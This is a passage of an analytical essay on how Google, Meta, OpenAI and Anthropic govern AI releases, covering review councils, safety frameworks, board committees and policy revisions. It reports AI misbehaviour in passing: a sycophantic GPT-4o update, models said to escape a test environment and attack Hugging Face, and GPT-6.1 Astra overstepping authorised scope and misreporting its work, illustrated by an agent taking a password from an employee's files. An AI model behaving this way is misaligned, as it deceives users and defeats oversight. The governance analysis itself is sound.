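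Gennai gave a different account. She said Bard was an experiment, not a product launch, so the reviewers should not have been giving an opinion on whether to go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in their document and added risks they had left out. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar,” And They Launched It Anyway* reports that she also said the decision was not hers alone. Senior leaders from other parts of the company had taken part, and they approved a launch under the label "experimental" with "appropriate disclaimers", as quoted in HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless*. A Google spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the company was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles.

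In both accounts, reviewers wrote a recommendation and their superior changed the document before it went further up. The accounts differ on whether the reviewers were entitled to make the recommendation and whether the edited version made the risks look smaller. Comparing the two drafts would answer the second question, but Google has not published them.

Even if Gennai's explanation is sincere, the review it describes may have been weak. If reviewers of an "experiment" could list risks but not advise against release, no reviewer at that level could object to the launch as a whole. The "experiment" label also mattered less to the public than to Google, because anyone admitted from the waiting list could ask Bard for advice about scuba diving.

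The editing matters even if the senior leaders would have launched Bard anyway. If they had read "do not release" and gone ahead, they would have overridden the recommendation, and someone could later have asked them why. With the recommendation removed, they would not have had to reject it. NASA's senior managers were in a similar position on the morning of the Challenger launch. Google could have avoided the problem by sending the senior leaders the reviewers' original document, with Gennai's objections attached as a separate note.

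### Google's councils and the late Gemini report

Google now has a more formal process for its most capable models. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Evaluators also set a lower alert threshold for each level to give the company time to prepare.

Under the February 2025 version of the framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan and submits it to one or more internal councils for approval. The framework names three: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached a critical level for misuse, its developers must write a safety case, and Google may make the model generally available only after the appropriate council finds the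 case adequate. In September 2025 Google extended this kind of review to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels in AI research.

On paper, this is a binding review that blocks release by default, a clear improvement on the Bard process. But the councils consist of Google insiders, and senior executives have led them. The 2025 framework does not explain how a council votes, who can overrule it, or whether a dissenting member can appeal to the board of Google's parent company. Google also decides which of the three councils is appropriate. A model below the critical levels does not need a safety case, so a great deal depends on the evaluations that place it there.

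On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Within days it was available to all users of the free Gemini app. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that Google would publish the report when it made the model generally available. She said Google had already carried out safety tests, but outsiders could see very little about them until April 16, when the company published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card. AI policy researchers criticised the card as thin, and fuller results came later.

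There is no evidence that Google skipped the safety review. If Doshi was right, the tests came before the release and only the publication was late. But during those three weeks, nobody outside the company could tell whether the review had been completed. Google had called the release an experiment, as it had with Bard two years earlier, and both times this changed what the company had to do while the model was already in public use.

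Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical capability level but had passed the alert threshold for attacks on computer networks. The company said it was speeding up its work on safeguards. The framework assigned such cases to the councils. Checking whether they had approved a response plan before March 25 would require the date of their decision, which model cards do not normally include. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international promise to be open about its safety testing. Google said it had kept its commitments.

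### Meta's questionnaire

Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to internal documents obtained by the US broadcaster NPR and reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). For years, teams of human reviewers had examined whether a feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content, and it could not go out to billions of users until they approved it.

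In the new process, the product team first fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, an AI system then gives an "instant decision" that lists the risks it has identified and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met them. A person reviews the project if it involves new kinds of risk or if the team asks for another opinion, but this is no longer the default.

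In Three Lines Model terms, Meta moved most of these decisions from the second line to the first. The people who build a feature now describe it, answer the questions about it and certify the result. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking and missed significant risks.

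A hypothetical team wants to let teenagers share their location with friends of friends. On the questionnaire, the team truthfully answers that the feature collects no new data, because the app already has the location, and that users can switch it off. The system returns a standard list of requirements, such as a clear notice, and the team meets them all. A reviewer who had worked on stalking cases might have asked whether a former boyfriend could find a girl through a mutual friend. The team did not think of this risk, so it had no reason to request a human review.

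The problem lies as much in how projects are sorted as in the software. Teams will tend to send projects to human reviewers when they have already spotted the risks, while projects with unnoticed risks get the instant decision. A better AI system would help if it asked good follow-up questions, but it would still start from the team's own description.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would keep using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But according to documents NPR saw, Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. These plans make it harder to accept the description "low-risk", since a change that affects children can look minor on a form. They do not prove that Meta automated all of those reviews.

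There is a reasonable case for automating some reviews. Reviewers who spend less time on minor changes, such as the colour of a button, have more time for features that use location. Software also applies the same checklist every time, regardless of pressure from colleagues. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quotes Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, who told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. She added that these systems need human checks. Critics include a former Meta executive, who told NPR anonymously that launching more features faster and with less scrutiny creates higher risks.

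The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, goes further than these critics. It argues that reviewers have to combine legal, ethical, privacy and security expertise, and that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people behave. It also points to Meta's chatbots, which held sexual conversations with minors until news reports led the company to change its rules. This example only partly supports EPIC's argument, because Meta's chatbot rules were bad and human reviewers applying them might have approved the same chatbots. But a human reviewer can object to a bad rule, whereas an automated system that checks a project against the rule will probably approve the project.

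### Privacy reviews under the FTC order

Meta is legally required to carry out privacy reviews. It has been under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, since 2012. In 2019 the FTC accused the company, then called Facebook, of breaking that agreement, and the company accepted a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order. The order, which took effect in 2020, requires a privacy review before Meta introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. Meta must also document the risks it finds and the safeguards it chooses.

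The order also requires an independent outside professional, whose appointment the FTC must approve, to assess every two years whether Meta's privacy programme works. The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on what Meta's management asserts. For the location feature, this could mean selecting it from a list of launches, reading the questionnaire, and checking whether the team's answers matched the product. Meta's new system makes such sampling more important, because in most cases no one else will have compared the answers with the product.

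But the assessor does not approve individual launches. A feature released in May might not be assessed until the following year, if it is sampled at all. The order is also about privacy, so it gives the assessor no general power to examine whether a feature harms teenagers' health or spreads falsehoods.

In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. It proposed to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied with the order. This would have turned the outside assessor's check every two years into a condition for launching new products. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and fought it in court.

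Meta defended its 2025 changes partly by saying it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme and was refining its processes as the programme matured, according to TechRepublic. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying that automated checks had reduced the need for manual reviews. The FTC order runs for 20 years, until 2040, and its duty to review each new product for privacy applies whether people or software do the reviewing. It is for the assessor and the FTC to judge whether an instant decision based on a team's own answers satisfies that duty.

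## OpenAI's advisory group and board safety committee

OpenAI's safety framework, version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), states who makes the final decision on a release and who can reverse it, which Google's framework does not. A panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can stop the release. The advisory group and the committee are both separate from the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shares with Microsoft.

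### From test results to a launch decision

Suppose OpenAI had built Heron, the imaginary model. Staff would first have to determine whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only employees use, if they are a substantial advance. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large jump in capability. The SAG decides unclear cases, so if someone brings it the question, a launch team can't exempt Heron from the framework just by calling it a minor update.

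Staff then run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and the ability to speed up AI research. They test a version of Heron that almost never refuses a request, because refusals would hide what the model can do. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide whether Heron has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory trial or attacks by human experts.

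Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

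Suppose Heron reaches High in cybersecurity. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which resembles a safety case. It lists the ways someone could cause severe harm with Heron, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

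The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises. Appendix B of the framework gives leadership every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so a slow review does not block a release by default, and leadership can go ahead without waiting for the group.

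A reasonable defence of this arrangement is that the chief executive answers to the board for the whole company, whereas a staff panel that could delay a launch indefinitely would answer to nobody. But he also chooses the advisory group's members and can reject their advice, and he might not reappoint a member for a second year if they object too often.

If leadership releases Heron against the SAG's advice, there should at least be an internal record, because OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and they can report suspected violations of the framework. Korbak, Wang and Balesni (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, later wrote directly to the SAG and the board committee. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases,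 with redactions where necessary, but it does not promise to tell the public if leadership overruled the SAG.

The SAG also depends on whoever writes the reports it receives. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which reported to the SAG regularly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, it matters who took over the testing and whether they also have launch dates to meet.

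### What the 2025 version changed

OpenAI published the first version, which it called a beta, in December 2023, and replaced it on April 15, 2025.

| | 2023 version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk no higher than medium with safeguards in place | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Persuasion | A tracked risk | Handled outside the framework |
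| Outside checks | Independent third parties would audit the results | Third parties test if OpenAI decides the release warrants it |
| Harmful actions by the model itself | One sentence | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability |

OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, Fortune (2025) reported, but this limit was less solid than it sounds, so the new condition for release is less clearly a weakening. Under the old rules, staff were supposed to measure the remaining risk by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. A model can refuse every dangerous question in such a test and still answer when a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals. OpenAI itself called this method flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique from the time of the change, agrees and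 supports the new requirement to test each safeguard directly.

The same critique objects that it is unclear what "sufficiently minimize" requires. The threshold for a safeguard might be one failure in ten attempts or one in a thousand. Under the 2023 version, an outsider could have pointed to a "high" score as evidence that a release broke the rules. Now the SAG decides what is sufficient for each release, and leadership can disagree.

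The critique accuses OpenAI of ignoring its 2023 promise on outside audits and calls the new wording "weaker but more honest". If that is right, OpenAI changed the rule to fit what it was already doing. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard process. The chief executive can therefore easily rewrite the requirements as well as decide whether a model meets them.

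### Lower safeguards after a rival's release

Version 2 also adds a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what is already there. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and much weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in the same area. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports its claim that they are more protective.

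Whether the clause makes sense depends mostly on what attackers do when a model refuses to help them. Suppose a rival's poorly safeguarded model enables 100 successful attacks a year, while OpenAI's model enables 2 with full safeguards and would enable 10 with relaxed ones. If the attackers behind the additional 8 would otherwise have carried them out with the rival's model, relaxing the safeguards adds no attacks, and OpenAI's legitimate users get a model that refuses less. If those attackers would have given up, or if the rival's model is bad at their kind of attack, relaxing the safeguards adds 8 attacks.

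Even then, the total rises only from 102 to 110, or about 8%. Someone who wanted the release could say this isn't a meaningful increase, even though OpenAI's own contribution would have grown fivefold. The same addition would raise the total by an even smaller percentage if the rival's record were worse.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* nevertheless supports the clause, arguing that it encourages honesty. A company that falls behind on safeguards will find it easier to admit this if its rules already allow for it, and the public then learns of the change. This support does not rest on trust that OpenAI will stay more protective than its rival, but on the view that a promise with published evidence is better than no promise. Fortune reported that other safety experts were split over the new version as a whole.

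The conditions prevent a race to the very bottom, since OpenAI must stay above the rival's level, but they still let the least careful developer in the industry set the level that everyone else has to beat. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the conditions were met. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, the company repeats that it would first verify the change in the risk landscape, but neither the announcement nor the framework requires an outsider to agree.

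Whenever the SAG assesses safeguards, it takes into account the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This less conspicuous provision may matter more in practice than the marginal-risk clause, because rivals' releases can influence an ordinary recommendation without OpenAI invoking the clause, and so without the public announcement that makes it defensible.

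### A board committee that first included the chief executive

The Safety and Security Committee began as a much weaker body. When OpenAI (2024) announced it on May 28, 2024, its members were four directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. Six of the nine members therefore worked at OpenAI, and one of them had the final say over the launches the committee would examine. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes.

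That review led to a new committee, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 16, 2024) described as an "independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman and the employees were no longer members.

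Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but OpenAI gave it this oversight "along with the full board", on which Altman still sat. The wording left it unclear whether the committee's four directors could stop a launch that the rest of the board wanted. OpenAI also said the committee would approve a unified framework with success criteria for launches. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published seven months later, does not mention the committee's approval in its procedure for making changes.

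### What the attorneys general obtained

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. This kind of for-profit company has a stated public purpose, and the change would let OpenAI raise capital more easily. A nonprofit had controlled the business since OpenAI first took outside investment. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26% of the new corporation and keep the power to appoint its directors. OpenAI had to negotiate the plan with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have opposed it.

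OpenAI and the California Attorney General signed a memorandum (2025) under which the safety committee stays with the nonprofit. The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model passes every threshold in OpenAI's framework. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On such matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the interests of shareholders. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out largely the same conditions.

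A chief executive can amend a company policy such as the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has made these promises to a state official, and disputes over California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent.

The two descriptions of the committee's power also imply different defaults. Under an approval right, a release cannot go ahead until the committee approves it, whereas under a power to halt releases, it goes ahead unless the committee acts in time. OpenAI has not published the contract, which would show which of these applies. California's wording adds that the right is to be "consistent with current practice", but the public does not know what that practice was.

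Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the power to request delays. He declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

Kolter disclosed a little more under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on the restructuring and its aftermath, quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. But it comes from the committee's own chair, and he gave no details that would let anyone check what the committee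 had found or what changed during the delay.

### The same people on both boards

The agreements require that Kolter sit only on the nonprofit's board. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information its directors get. The committee's three other members were also directors of the company when the restructuring took effect. A director on both boards might hear how much revenue a launch will bring, and the next day have to decide whether it is safe without considering that figure. Nobody can observe whether she considers only what the law requires.

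Both states therefore required OpenAI to appoint, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors that July, but put them on both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The report also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, so the committee's part-time members seem to rely on the people they supervise for information. A year earlier, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode had told the Associated Press that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

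OpenAI then appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked there from 2017 to 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 9, 2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition. It also gives the committee a second technical expert, one who had already criticised OpenAI in public, but an additional director can't do the work of a staff.

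### GPT-4o, tested in a week

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024. The Preparedness Framework was five months old and still in its first version. In July, The Washington Post reported that the safety team had to squeeze its tests for severe risks into a single week. One unnamed source told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

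An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. These accounts agree on the timetable but differ on whether it did any damage.

People familiar with the project told The Wall Street Journal that staff had worked from incomplete data and that a later analysis found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The system card OpenAI published in August 2024 rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other categories, which was within the limit for release. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI reduced the problem or revised its analysis between May and August, but the card does not show what the Safety Advisory Group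 knew on launch day.

The framework gave the final decision to Altman or someone he had designated. OpenAI has not published the SAG's recommendation. The board's safety committee played no part because the board created it fifteen days after the launch. OpenAI ran the required tests, but if the Post's sources are right, a fixed launch date left little room for any result except approval.

### An update that testers thought was off

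On April 25, 2025, ten days after publishing version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged them when they were angry or about to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In a post-mortem that May, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its pre-launch review. Automated tests looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's launch checks did not test for sycophancy, so these testers had only an impression to set against favourable results, a difficulty Roger Boisjoly had also faced on the eve of the Challenger launch. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of those results and later called that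 the wrong decision.

One cause was that OpenAI had begun to reward the model in training partly for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The user trial had the same flaw because it also counted approval as success, so it was a less independent check than it appeared.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of qualitative judgements and even when user trials looked good. This tightened the release gate, because testers' concerns could now count against favourable statistics. OpenAI did not say in its post-mortem who would weigh the two, or whether a tester could appeal to the SAG or the board.

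It also doesn't name the person who approved the update or mention any review by the SAG or the committee. The framework probably didn't require one, because an incremental update needs SAG review only if it brings an unexpected jump in capability, and flattery isn't one of the three tracked areas. OpenAI had just removed persuasion, the old category closest to flattery, from the framework. The committee had a wider remit. Kolter later told the Associated Press that it included chatbots' effects on mental health, but this helps only if someone thinks an update is important enough to bring to the committee.

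### Critical capability before the rules were ready

When OpenAI wrote Version 2 of the framework, it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them. It expected to update the framework before its models reached that level.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Shortly before, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On August 18, the company announced that it was rewriting its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The most concrete new requirement was closer monitoring of its most capable models during training, which requires roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

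Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and described the safeguards it would use. OpenAI planned to offer the model "soon" to a limited group, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. Version 2 was still in force. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained.

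OpenAI can reply that version 2 required it to specify the safeguards, not to put them in the framework itself, and that the September post did specify them. That may satisfy the wording, but it does little for independence, because the company wrote the standard for Astra after Astra was built and waiting for release. The standard may still be fair, but people outside the company cannot tell whether it is.

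OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. The closest document is its November 18 post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes three stages (research, internal use and external release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The post also mentions safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It is looser than version 2 about who decides. Version 2 has the SAG review every release within its scope, but in the post OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" could be careless drafting, or it could mean that the SAG no longer reviews every case.

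In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach and said that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. Violating the new framework can bring penalties under California law, but Not For Private Gain says it omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop development at the Critical level and the SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. The new framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, and it leaves outside input optional.

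If the critics have described the document correctly, a state could penalise OpenAI for breaking the weaker set of promises, while the SAG's role depends on a policy that leadership can change. It may still be sensible for a company to promise a regulator less than it intends to do.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised, or for how it reported on its work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on the trade-off behind this, between a lazy model that gives up at the first obstacle and one that never gives up and may do things nobody allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

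For example, an agent asked to fix a company's website might find that it lacks the server password. A lazy agent would stop there, while an overeager one would look for the password in an employee's files, finish the job and report only that the website works. A user trial would be a poor way to catch this problem because many customers would be happy with the result.

Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of OpenAI's concerns about a model outweighing the commercial reasons for releasing it. The published reasons resemble the behaviour problems that OpenAI promised in 2025 would block a launch. They also fit version 2, which lists consistently following instructions as one way to show that a highly capable model is safe. OpenAI has not said which rule it applied.

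OpenAI also has not said who made the decision. Jain announced the reasons, but under version 2 a head of safety systems does not have the final say. The SAG may have advised against release and leadership agreed, the board's committee may have required the delay, or leadership may have acted before either of them had to. If the committee stopped a launch that leadership wanted, that would show it can overrule leadership. If leadership chose to hold the model back, the decision may have been a good one, but it reveals little about what would happen if a future chief executive wanted to go ahead.

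## Anthropic's scaling policy and who may change its rules

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version in mid-November. It sets out who decides whether work on a model may continue and who can change the policy. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website, so outsiders can see how each revision changed the rules.

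### How Anthropic reaches a decision

The policy's main document is the Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and its riskiest internal ones. Anthropic's specialists write it, and their colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude also reviewed part of the *Risk Report* (2026).

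The report and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models, so the colleagues' comments are only advisory. Because the policy requires approval from both, the RSO alone should in principle be able to block a report. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and no rule about who can dismiss the RSO.

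The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after Amodei and the RSO have approved it. The trustees elect directors of Anthropic and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees receive regular briefings, and since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. They cannot veto an ordinary release. If they think the chief executive takes too many risks, they can elect directors who might restrain or replace him, but this would be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

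The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models already pose a similar risk. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases lacks this safeguard. The requirement applies only if the comparison with rivals played "a major role" in the decision. The RSO, one of the two people who can otherwise approve the report together, makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may also decide whether the board and the trust need to approve it.

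Suppose Anthropic had built Heron. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model, so it could launch Heron in July without waiting for the next one. The RSO would have to approve the launch. If Heron were significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic would also have to publish an analysis of its risks at release. For internal use, Anthropic would have 30 days to publish such an analysis after determining that Heron posed significantly greater risks than its predecessors. Its engineers could therefore use Heron for a month before anyone outside the company learned of those risks.

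### Staff reports and known failures

Employees can anonymously report suspected violations of the scaling policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. Complaints about the RSO can go to a director. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, protect the employees who make them, and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. If it confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly but can choose whether to tell the public. Anthropic (2026) published new reporting rules in March that also let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

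These channels work only if employees know enough to notice a problem. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted copy for the rest. Anthropic said some of the material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a fast-growing company. The change is a sensible precaution against leaks, but fewer employees can now notice if a public report omits something important.

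About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's first version:

| Shortfall | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
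| It replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy | Rewrote the ambiguous passage |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold margin before a danger threshold | Replaced the margin with a more general requirement |

Anthropic judged that none of these cases had posed more than minimal risk, and a three-day delay probably did no harm. It also disclosed them voluntarily. But in three of the four cases it responded by changing the rule, so the same conduct would comply the following year. Some of those changes may have improved the tests, since Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed work.

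A later failure was more serious. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that are supposed to block dangerous requests and answers. The gap led Anthropic to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. Nobody noticed it during those eleven months, so even the best reporting channel would not have helped. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists other incidents from the same document, including AI agents that had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. Such an incident does not necessarily breach the policy, which requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described.

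### A footnote changed before Claude Opus 4

Amodei and the RSO also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect. There is no waiting period in which outsiders could object. Anthropic's changelog explains each revision but does not record how the directors voted or what the trustees advised, so the public knows little about how the approval rule has been applied.

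In May 2025 Anthropic revised its requirements for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons. One part, the ASL-3 Security Standard, is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) explicitly excluded only one group of insiders from the threats the standard covers, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

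The company called this a minor revision to a footnote. But the revision extended the exclusion to cover, for example, an engineer who knows Heron's security system well and decides to copy and sell the weights without help from any government. The exclusion now also covers an employee blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service of modest ability.

Anthropic argued that the main danger from a model at this level was that large numbers of people might get dangerous help from it. It said a jailbreak that anyone could use was more likely to cause this than theft, and that only a few employees could steal the weights anyway. For models that speed up AI research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the model. The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but Anthropic gives too little weight to the risk that a single thief could pass the weights to many others, who could run the model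 without the company's filters.

It is unclear from the changelog whether Anthropic's security would have met the old wording. If it would have, the launch did not depend on the edit; otherwise, Anthropic changed the standard while a model that fell short of it was waiting for release. An assessor could have settled the question by comparing the security measures with version 2.1, and publishing the assessment with the new footnote would have made the timing much less suspicious.

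### Version 3.0 drops the promise to pause

Anthropic presented version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's website has marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions but lists none for this one.

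| | Version 2.2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training or release without adequate safeguards | Ruled out | Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Rivals' behaviour | Did not affect the commitment | Determines when Anthropic promises to delay |
| Strictest safety measures | Required of Anthropic | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Company goals | Requirements to meet | Public targets that Anthropic grades itself on |

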